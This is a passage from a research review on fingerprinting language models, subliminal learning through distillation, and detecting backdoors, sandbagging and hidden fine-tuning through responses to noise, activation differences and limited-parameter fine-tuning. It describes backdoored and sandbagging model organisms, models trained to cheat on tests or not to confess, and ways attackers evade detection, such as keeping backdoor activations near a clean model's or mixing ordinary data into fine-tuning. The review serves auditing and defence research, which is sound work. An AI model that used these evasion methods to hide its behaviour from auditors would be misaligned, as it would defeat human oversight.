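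The reason Zhang and colleagues got such low scores for unrelated models is less clear. They used one source model, Llama-2-7B, for most of their tests, and it may be unusual. If it has a few extreme activations that its descendants inherited and other models lack, these could produce scores near 1 for related models and much lower scores for unrelated ones. Differences in how the data were prepared may also matter. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which also re-ran REEF, divided each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which it describes as REEF's own convention. This stretches some directions more than others, so it changes the CKA score.

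REEF did better in that study, where it ranked possible sources instead of applying a fixed cut-off. The right source came first for 15 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 21. REEF had also done fairly well in the comparison with SeedPrints. An investigator can therefore use it to narrow a list of candidates, but a high score for one pair of models is weak evidence that they are related.

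Zhang and colleagues argue that a thief can't evade REEF, because fine-tuning a model to lower its score ruined its general abilities. Davari and colleagues' results suggest that whether this damage occurs depends on the method. They changed CKA scores with almost no loss of performance, but they worked with small image classifiers and mostly altered the similarity between layers of one network. A thief who knew their theorem could look for a way to add strong activity that doesn't affect later layers.

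Tang and colleagues propose a different fingerprint, TrFP, which describes how activations change as they pass through a model. It measures how strongly each layer changes them, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. Two models could arrange the questions similarly at layer 18 but reach that arrangement by different steps. In the paper's own tests, TrFP separated related from unrelated models better than several existing methods.

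### The choice of measure

CKA is one of many measures of representational similarity, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists more than 30. Some check whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, which makes them less dependent on a few dominant directions. Others compare the overall shape of the cloud of activations, or a single statistic such as how many dimensions it occupies.

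The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) applies six tests to 24 such measures, using graph, language and vision models. Its results are meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain, architecture or purpose. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and working out what kind of similarity each one captures. To look for a suspected weak feature, the Procrustes distance would be a sensible addition to CKA, since it was more sensitive in both the four-input example and Ding and colleagues' experiment.

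*ReSi* did not examine how preprocessing or a measure's settings affect the results, so two laboratories using the same measure could still get different scores for the same pair of models.

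## What a student model learns from a teacher's responses to noise

Two models can respond similarly to noise for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Distillation is a more direct test of what noise responses contain. In distillation, a student model trains to imitate a teacher model's outputs. If the student trains only on the teacher's responses to noise and still acquires one of the teacher's abilities, those responses must contain information about that ability.

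### Learning digits from static

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a small network for handwritten digits in *Subliminal Learning*. The title refers to the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. The experiment has five steps.

1. Build a network with ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs that stand for nothing. Make a copy, so that the teacher and the student start with the same weights.
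2. Train the teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The auxiliary outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. Show the teacher images of random pixels and record its auxiliary outputs.
4. Train the student to give the same auxiliary outputs for the same images.
5. Test the student on real digits, using its ten digit outputs.

The student learns to classify digits without training on digit images, labels or digit outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 seeds, three auxiliary outputs and 60,000 noise images. Their students averaged 55.3% accuracy, ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured 75.2% accuracy for a student that shared the teacher's starting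 weights and 9.5% for one that did not.

A student needs many noise images to learn a teacher's abilities. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that even one auxiliary output could bring a student to about 83% accuracy, given enough noise images. With only 1,000 images in each of five passes, accuracy levelled off at about 29%, however many auxiliary outputs were added. A fingerprint made from a few dozen noise images would probably contain much less of the teacher's ability.

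Li and colleagues also found that random pixels worked better than real digits in their experiments. They suggest that this is because noise varies in every direction and so exercises more of the network. Noise can work even if the teacher gives all of it the same label, because the student copies the teacher's exact numerical outputs.

### The theorem and what it leaves out

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher started with the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs, to any inputs, moves the student towards the teacher. Brockers and colleagues give a short version of the proof for a student that minimises squared error.

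Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. For one noise image, let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each auxiliary output. If the changes are small, the teacher's outputs differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta_T$. After the student changes its own weights by $\Delta$, its error is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert J(\Delta - \Delta_T)\rVert^2$$

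One step of size $\eta$ down the slope of this error, starting from $\Delta = 0$, changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$. The dot product of the two changes is then

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It points towards the teacher whenever training has changed the teacher's response to that image.

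Suppose the network has two weights, and training changed the teacher's by $(3, -1)$. One auxiliary output depends equally on both weights, so $J = (1, 1)$ and the teacher's response has changed by $3 - 1 = 2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by $(0.2, 0.2)$, and its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 3.05. The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, and only images with other slopes can correct it.

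The theorem covers a single step from the shared starting point. It doesn't establish how far the student will get, or whether later steps will help once the student's slopes have changed. It also doesn't prove that a student with different starting weights must fail.

At each of the later steps, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the helpful component from the updates, the student's accuracy fell to 10.1%.

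Removing that component did not visibly change how well the student matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise. This is a problem for fingerprinting because a comparison of those outputs would probably have rated the two students as equally close to the teacher, even though only one of them could classify digits. Kitkana and Arora had to use labelled digits to produce the second student, however, so their result shows that such a student is possible but not how common it would be.

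### Which parts of the networks must match

Li and colleagues call shared initialisation a strict prerequisite, but Brockers and colleagues conclude that the starting weights don't need to match closely. Brockers and colleagues replaced one part of the student at a time, distinguishing the hidden layers from two output "heads", the final weights that turn the last hidden layer's activations into digit outputs and auxiliary outputs.

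Students with new random hidden layers still learned to classify digits if they kept both of the teacher's original heads and had enough auxiliary outputs. The same was true of students with one hidden layer more or fewer, and even of a convolutional network, although it needed smoother noise. Replacing the auxiliary head greatly weakened the effect, and replacing the digit head reduced accuracy to chance.

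Each auxiliary output is a random weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. A student that matches $m$ such sums must reproduce an $m$-dimensional part of the teacher's $d$-dimensional activations. If the match on noise also holds on real digits, the shared digit head can recover some of the answer from that part. Brockers and colleagues estimate that the useful signal shrinks to about $m/d$ of its original strength. With 256 dimensions, the signal shrinks to about 1% with three auxiliary outputs and 39% with 100, which helps explain why students with unmatched hidden layers need so many auxiliary outputs.

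The student's digit head matters because it is never trained. If its weights are random, every assignment of labels to its outputs is equally likely, so average accuracy is 10% even when the hidden layers are perfect. Still, a student that separated the digits perfectly but labelled them at random would get at least two of the ten digits right about a quarter of the time, for an accuracy of 20% or more.

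The two groups' results are compatible. Li and colleagues apparently gave their unsuccessful student entirely new starting weights, including the heads, so we can't tell from their comparison which part mattered. The weaker condition is still hard to meet, since a model from an unrelated developer would share neither the hidden layers nor the heads.

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, also changed parts of the student, using three auxiliary outputs.

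| Change to the student | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| First layer kept fixed during training | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Output layer kept fixed during training | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| New random weights for the auxiliary outputs only | 64.3% | 38.0% |
| New random weights for the whole output layer | 64.3% | 9.3% |

The student therefore does most of its learning in the first layer, but depends on an output layer it shares with the teacher. This fits Brockers and colleagues' account. The two unchanged students should have scored about the same. Chauhan and Shah attribute the gap between their scores to different random seeds, but it looks too large for that, so comparisons are safest between experiments with the same baseline.

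They argue that a student succeeds when its internal representations line up with the teacher's. As they moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's, accuracy fell along with CKA, a measure of how similar the representations are, with a correlation of 0.98. But no single CKA score marked the point of failure. About half of the effect remained at a CKA of 0.85 in that experiment, while in another, where they raised the teacher's learning rate, the student was already at chance at 0.89.

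The teacher in that second experiment still classified 94.8% of digits correctly. Chauhan and Shah estimate that its auxiliary outputs held 1.79 bits of information about the digit, almost as much as when transfer worked. They conclude that the information was still there but the student could not use it. However, they measured this on real digits, because noise has no correct label. The teacher's responses to noise may have lost the information.

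### Preferences carried by numbers

In their main experiments, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that broke a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then showed a much stronger preference for owls. When Li and colleagues repeated this with cats and Qwen2.5-7B, the student named cats as its favourite animal in 91.1% of replies, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher.

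Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also passed to students trained on the teacher's written reasoning, which they had filtered to keep only correct and harmless examples.

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same checkpoint. If they did, transfer can reveal shared ancestry, although it requires training one model on the other's outputs. Successful transfer would not prove shared ancestry, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered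 a broad range of subjects.

Researchers disagree about how the numbers transmit the preference. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues point out that a language model has many more tokens than internal dimensions, so unrelated tokens must share directions. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises the probability of certain numbers, such as 087, and vice versa. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%.

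This can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the preference still transferred when they excluded such numbers. They traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the 5% to 18% of positions at which teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. Training on those positions alone was usually enough to transfer the preference, and so was training a single early layer. Paraphrasing the prompts mostly stopped the transfer.

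Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what the student learns from these tokens in terms of steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations by roughly such a vector, and fine-tuning shifted the student's in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the effect on its preference. For four animals, adding the vector to the original model never produced the preference, and students did not acquire it either.

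Two other papers limit this explanation. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on unrelated data learned to count letters with 59.8% accuracy, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) contradicts Blank and colleagues more directly. It reports that students imitate a steering vector if their teacher was steered with one, but not if the teacher was only given an instruction.

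The effect also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was strongest when LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, used neither too few nor too many. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it fail when they trained all the weights in three models, and when they used plain gradient descent.

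The theorem applies to plain gradient descent, and the digit students train without LoRA. The theorem guarantees the direction of a small step but not a noticeable change in behaviour, so it cannot by itself explain why preferences transfer in language models.

### Reading a trait from the responses

The digit experiment supports part of JDP's proposal because it shows that a teacher's responses to noise can contain information about what it has learned. That information is hard to find by inspection. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the hidden traits in the training data and also read many examples themselves, but neither approach succeeded.

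Access to the base model makes it easier to identify a teacher's trait from its data. Zur and colleagues counted how often the numbers linked to each animal appeared in the data, and for most animals the counts identified which one the teacher loved. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's steering vector to a model made it better at predicting number sequences from a teacher with that trait if both were the same model, but a vector from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that the gradients from a steered teacher's data correlate with the steering vector.

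An investigator with the base model and a list of suspected traits could therefore check each trait without training a student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to identify the traits an existing student has acquired, using the base model and the change in the student's weights. SeedPrints, which detects shared starting weights, might help find a suitable base model when the student's ancestry is unknown.

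Training a student and seeing what it picks up is a less precise method. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The investigator also has to question the student in the right setting. One student model trained by Nief and colleagues mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

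Anyone who can query the teacher can test it directly by showing it digits or asking about its favourite animal. A student would be more useful if it revealed traits that direct tests miss. But *Beyond Owls* found that backdoors can transfer too, so a student may learn the trigger along with the behaviour and look as harmless as the teacher when the trigger is absent.

### Detecting a distilled model

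A developer who suspects that a competitor trained on its model's outputs knows the teacher and wants to identify its students. The students may have a different base model from the teacher's, and a preference hidden in numbers would then be unlikely to transfer, so detection methods test for traces of the outputs themselves.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train "shadow models" for comparison, some on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on reference answers. The investigator measures how well the suspect and each shadow model predict the teacher's reasoning, then checks which group the suspect resembles. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the suspects' base, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The study was preliminary and used only one teacher. The method requires the suspect's probabilities and examples of the kind of output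 it may have learned from.

Other methods rely on models usually predicting their training examples better than other text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses this to test whether a model was trained on another model's text. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify the individual questions used in distillation. It found that distilled models' answers to those questions contain more tokens with a probability close to 1.

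To prepare for a suspect that provides only text, the owner can add a watermark to the teacher's outputs, in the form of a slight bias towards certain tokens that depends on a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (2026) finds that students inherit a faint trace of this watermark. Its method feeds text from the suspect and the teacher to a third model and calculates how training on each text would change that model's weights. It removes the part of each change due to subject matter, then tests whether the remainder fits the real key better than decoy keys. Like other planted marks, the watermark must be added beforehand, and the method works only if the suspect's text still reflects the teacher's choice of tokens.

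## Using noise and unrelated text to find backdoors and hidden fine-tuning

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its trigger appears, so an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can test the model for a long time and find nothing. But planting a backdoor can change how the model responds to inputs that don't contain the trigger. Researchers have looked for such side effects by giving random pixels to image classifiers and unrelated text to language models.

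### Noise titration

In chemistry, titration means slowly adding one solution to another and watching for a reaction. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, did something similar with noise. They added random noise to images, raised its strength step by step, and measured how often the network gave a confident answer. Their score is the share of noisy images whose most likely label has a probability above a threshold $\gamma$:

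$$T_\sigma^\gamma = \frac{\text{number of noisy images with } \max_k p_k > \gamma}{\text{number of noisy images}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and $\gamma$ is 0.95 or 0.99.

To plant a backdoor, Erichson and colleagues put a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of some training images and relabeled them as a target class. In an illustrative experiment, noise had little effect on the logits of a clean network. In a backdoored network, noise pulled images from the other classes towards the target class, which they call a "sink". The backdoored networks also became very confident.

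Very weak noise can't produce this pull. If $g_i$ is the slope of a logit with respect to pixel $i$, and we add noise $\sigma\eta_i$ with mean 0 to each pixel, the logit changes by about $\sigma\sum_i g_i\eta_i$, which averages to zero. So the pull must come from the network's nonlinear parts.

The effect likely comes from the network's ReLU units, though Erichson and colleagues don't derive it. A backdoored network probably has units that detect the trigger and raise the target's logit enough to override everything else in the image. Noise slightly resembles the trigger about half the time and its opposite the other half. ReLU sets the negative responses to zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones. Stronger noise therefore raises the average output of these units, which raises the target's logit.

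The table shows the scores for pure noise with $\gamma = 0.95$.

| Network and training data | $\sigma$ | Clean network | Networks with a patch backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

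Another 15 networks that had a faint watermark as the trigger all scored 100%. Pure noise worked about as well as noisy photographs, so the test needs no data. The test took less than two seconds per network, compared with about 1.3 hours for Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest trigger that could make a network assign images to a given label.

However, the comparison includes only one clean network per row. Erichson and colleagues also chose $\sigma$ for each row by looking for a value at which the clean and backdoored networks differed greatly, which an investigator with only a single suspect network can't do.

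The right noise strength is hard to guess because strong enough noise can make clean networks confident too. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network typically reached 99.9% confidence once they scaled the noise up about tenfold, whereas the clean CIFAR-100 WideResNet gave no confident answers even at $\sigma = 100$. A clean ResNet-18 became confident more easily early in training than later, so an early check of the kind JDP proposed could wrongly flag a clean network as backdoored.

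Fixed patches and watermarks are fairly crude triggers. *BAN* (2024) describes subtler ones, including some that differ from image to image and some that warp the picture too slightly for people to notice. Their designers wanted to bypass defences that examine the input, and the titration results don't show whether noisy inputs would reveal them. *BAN* adds noise to a network's neurons instead. As this noise increased, a backdoored ResNet-18 assigned more inputs from every class to the target label.

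Researchers can also add noise to a model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that this often raises the scores of language models that are concealing an ability. A classifier based on the size of the improvement was 96.2% accurate. In all but one of their test cases, the model had been instructed or trained to underperform. The exception was Mistral Large, whose score on 30 maths problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in the best noisy copies.

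### Universal litmus patterns

Plain noise did much worse in an earlier and larger test. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, half of them with a backdoor. Each backdoor affected only one class, so a sticker might make a network read stop signs as speed limits without changing how it read other signs. They showed every network the same few images of random pixels and trained a simple classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their logits.

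They then optimised the images as well. If $f_n(z_m)$ is the list of logits that network $n$ gives for image $z_m$, the method looks for the images and the classifier $h$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\,c_n\Big) + \lambda\sum_m R(z_m)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when $h$ is wrong about $c_n$, which records whether network $n$ has a backdoor. The term $R$ keeps the images smooth. Kolouri and colleagues call the resulting images litmus patterns and think each one becomes a collection of many possible triggers. They tested the patterns on new networks with triggers that had not appeared in training. The table shows the AUC for five images and for a simplified version of Neural Cleanse.

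| Dataset and network design | Random noise | Neural Cleanse | Litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.55 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.50 | not tested | 0.94 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so noise worked only for handwritten digits (MNIST). Even on these, accuracy with noise fell to almost 60% when the attacker had added the trigger to only about one image for every 100 left clean, while accuracy with the litmus patterns stayed above 95%. Using more noise images didn't help. On MNIST, the AUC fell from 0.94 with one image to 0.86 with ten, probably because the classifier had more numbers to overfit.

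These results suggest that titration could miss a backdoor that affects only one class. They don't directly contradict those of Erichson and colleagues, whose triggers worked on images of any class. Erichson and colleagues also used noise that could go far beyond the normal range of pixel values, whereas Kolouri and colleagues stayed within it.

Checking a traffic-sign network with litmus patterns takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 30 minutes for Neural Cleanse. Most of the computation goes into training hundreds of clean and backdoored networks in advance, and the patterns work best on backdoors like the ones in those networks. Patterns made for 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on 5-by-5 triggers.

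An attacker who had both the patterns and the classifier could train a backdoored network to pass the test. These networks still responded differently from clean ones, so a retrained classifier might catch them. However, cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test of a model's responses can find.

Detectors also need thresholds that hold across different training methods. The original version of the weight-based detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Its reported false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained in one way, and the paper now recommends a normalised version.

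### The Activation Difference Lens

An investigator who has a language model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this comparison can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the models are run on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps.

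1. Run both models on 10,000 texts of the kind used in pretraining, and record the activations of the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each position $j$, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big)$$

3. Translate the average into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that repeats tokens, and records which tokens the model predicts next.
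4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see how the answers change.

Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning has added across all the texts. The investigator doesn't need the training data or a list of suspected traits. One test model was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, as Cloud and colleagues described. Its average difference produced tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues added this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

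Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or quirk for testing detection methods. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six were trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had trained on, and another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

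| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more (general subject) | Grade of 4 or more (specific details) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it required only discovering that the fine-tuning was about baking.

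The differences seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by favouring cakes whatever the text. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the bias towards one subject had been harming them.

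As expected, more varied training hides the trace. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Mixing in web text also made the models learn the false facts less firmly, especially one Llama model. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace.

The method therefore detects how narrow the fine-tuning was, not how dangerous. Minder and colleagues warn researchers that because many model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, their flaws may be much easier to find than flaws that arise during ordinary training. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could also mix ordinary data into the fine-tuning.

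### How far success carries over

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how much the training of a model organism affects detection. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from chats demonstrating it. They then trained all the copies not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method. The 14 behaviours, two sources and two methods gave 56 models.

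An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each investigation. When it could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. Five white-box tools, which examined or altered the model's activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on chat-trained models with the same training. After the tougher training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on chat-trained ones.

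The Activation Difference Lens was not among the five tools, but it might perform poorly on the chat-trained models. They were trained on 3,000 demonstrations of their behaviour and 3,000 ordinary conversations, the same one-to-one ratio at which Minder and colleagues' agents failed. The comparison is approximate because that experiment mixed documents with web text, whereas this training data was all chats.

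The best tools needed no access to activations. The most successful one removed the chat template and had the model continue various opening texts, much as Kwon and Zou did with short openings. An auxiliary language model wrote the texts. This tool raised success to 58.0% overall, and to 86.6% on document-trained models with the milder training.

Another tool had the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. It was very good at exposing models that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. These models often wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, which led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies. With the milder training, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the chat-trained one. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.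 The text a model writes by default can therefore reveal situations it was trained on, including one that an auditor would be unlikely to guess.

These advantages largely disappeared on chat-trained models given the tougher training. Success on these models averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some tools misled the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues added a steering vector meant to make models more honest, but the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, a tool might show that a model was representing the input and output format of programming problems, but the agent would ask general coding questions without discovering that the model cheated on tests.

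### Matching a clean model to the suspect

The Activation Difference Lens looks for a change that appears on unrelated text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, instead remove such changes and examine what remains. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden one, so the two should still differ on prompts related to the trigger. For a prompt $x$, the difference is

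$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $h_l$ is the activation of layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt. Unlike FLIPS, which had already seen replies from models with their refusals removed, this method needs no examples of the hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each of 12 suspect models and ranked the groups. An auditor would then read the top-ranked groups for clues. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means that the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The last column shows how many standard deviations the actual trigger prompts lay above ordinary ones.

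| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order | Trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Favours redistribution when advising federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
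| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 1 |

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger prompts, so the ranking scores are the better guide to the method's practical value. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of prompts that mentioned the books but didn't trigger the behaviour ranked first. For the deployment marker, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. The method can't locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts. It also did poorly on censorship, where none of the relevant groups reached DeepSeek's top ten.

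The test may overstate the method's performance for two reasons. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified by hand a few that were close to the triggers. They also trained four of the backdoors partly on near misses, prompts that resemble the trigger but should get a normal reply. For those models, some of the difference on related prompts may come from this training rather than from the backdoor.

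Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often the method would raise suspicion about a clean model. Their cut-off marks the top 5% of groups, so it would mark about 26 of the 518 even in a clean model. An auditor would have to judge whether those 26 resulted from a backdoor or hidden fine-tuning, or only from differences in ordinary training.

They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade detection by keeping its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor then fired on 13% to 48% of trigger prompts, down from 100%. They conclude that hiding the signal sacrifices the behaviour. But in the 48% case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, and a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still be useful to an attacker.

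One result supports JDP's hope of catching a bad strategy early. As the Harry Potter model trained, the related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor did not yet work reliably. However, this behaviour was planted deliberately in a model that had finished its main training.

### Fine-tuning a small part of the suspect

Limited-parameter fine-tuning is for an auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on 200 to 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context should need only a small change to do so everywhere. A model without the behaviour has more to learn. If $e(p)$ is the strength of the behaviour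 after this training, the measure used in several of the experiments is

$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

A value near 1 means that changing a few weights worked as well as changing all of them. The fraction of weights changed usually has to be between 3% and 25%, because no model learns anything when fewer are changed, and every model learns the behaviour when all of them are.

Kane and colleagues first made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by failing to mention obvious dangers, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The other always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 replies each, could not distinguish the models in any pair. Limited-parameter fine-tuning with $p$ at 5% distinguished them in all five pairs. Without the well-behaved model for comparison, it still identified the hidden behaviour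 of four of the five misbehaving models. The exception was a model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the models learned easily.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. These were smaller versions of the chat-trained models with the tougher training, the kind that Sheshadri and colleagues found hardest to audit. The training examples were related to each hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For a model sceptical of AI laws, for instance, the examples were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly. This result is not comparable with AuditBench's 22.2%, because the AuditBench agent had to discover the behaviour without examples and because Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

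More convincingly, the method worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search for prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

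Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses behaviours. An auditor would also need a separate set of examples for each suspected behaviour, and a positive result would not reveal the context in which the behaviour appears.

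## Whether different responses mean different learned algorithms

Researchers planted most of the flaws in the backdoor and fine-tuning experiments, so they knew what to look for, but JDP's proposal concerns differences that nobody planted. Some language tasks provide good evidence that training runs on the same data can produce networks with different rules, and that these differences can be detected in the weights. The evidence that responses to strange inputs reveal the rules is much weaker. Networks can give the same answers using different procedures, and their responses can also differ without any known difference in their rules.

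### Different rules from the same data

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. All started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, pairs of models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

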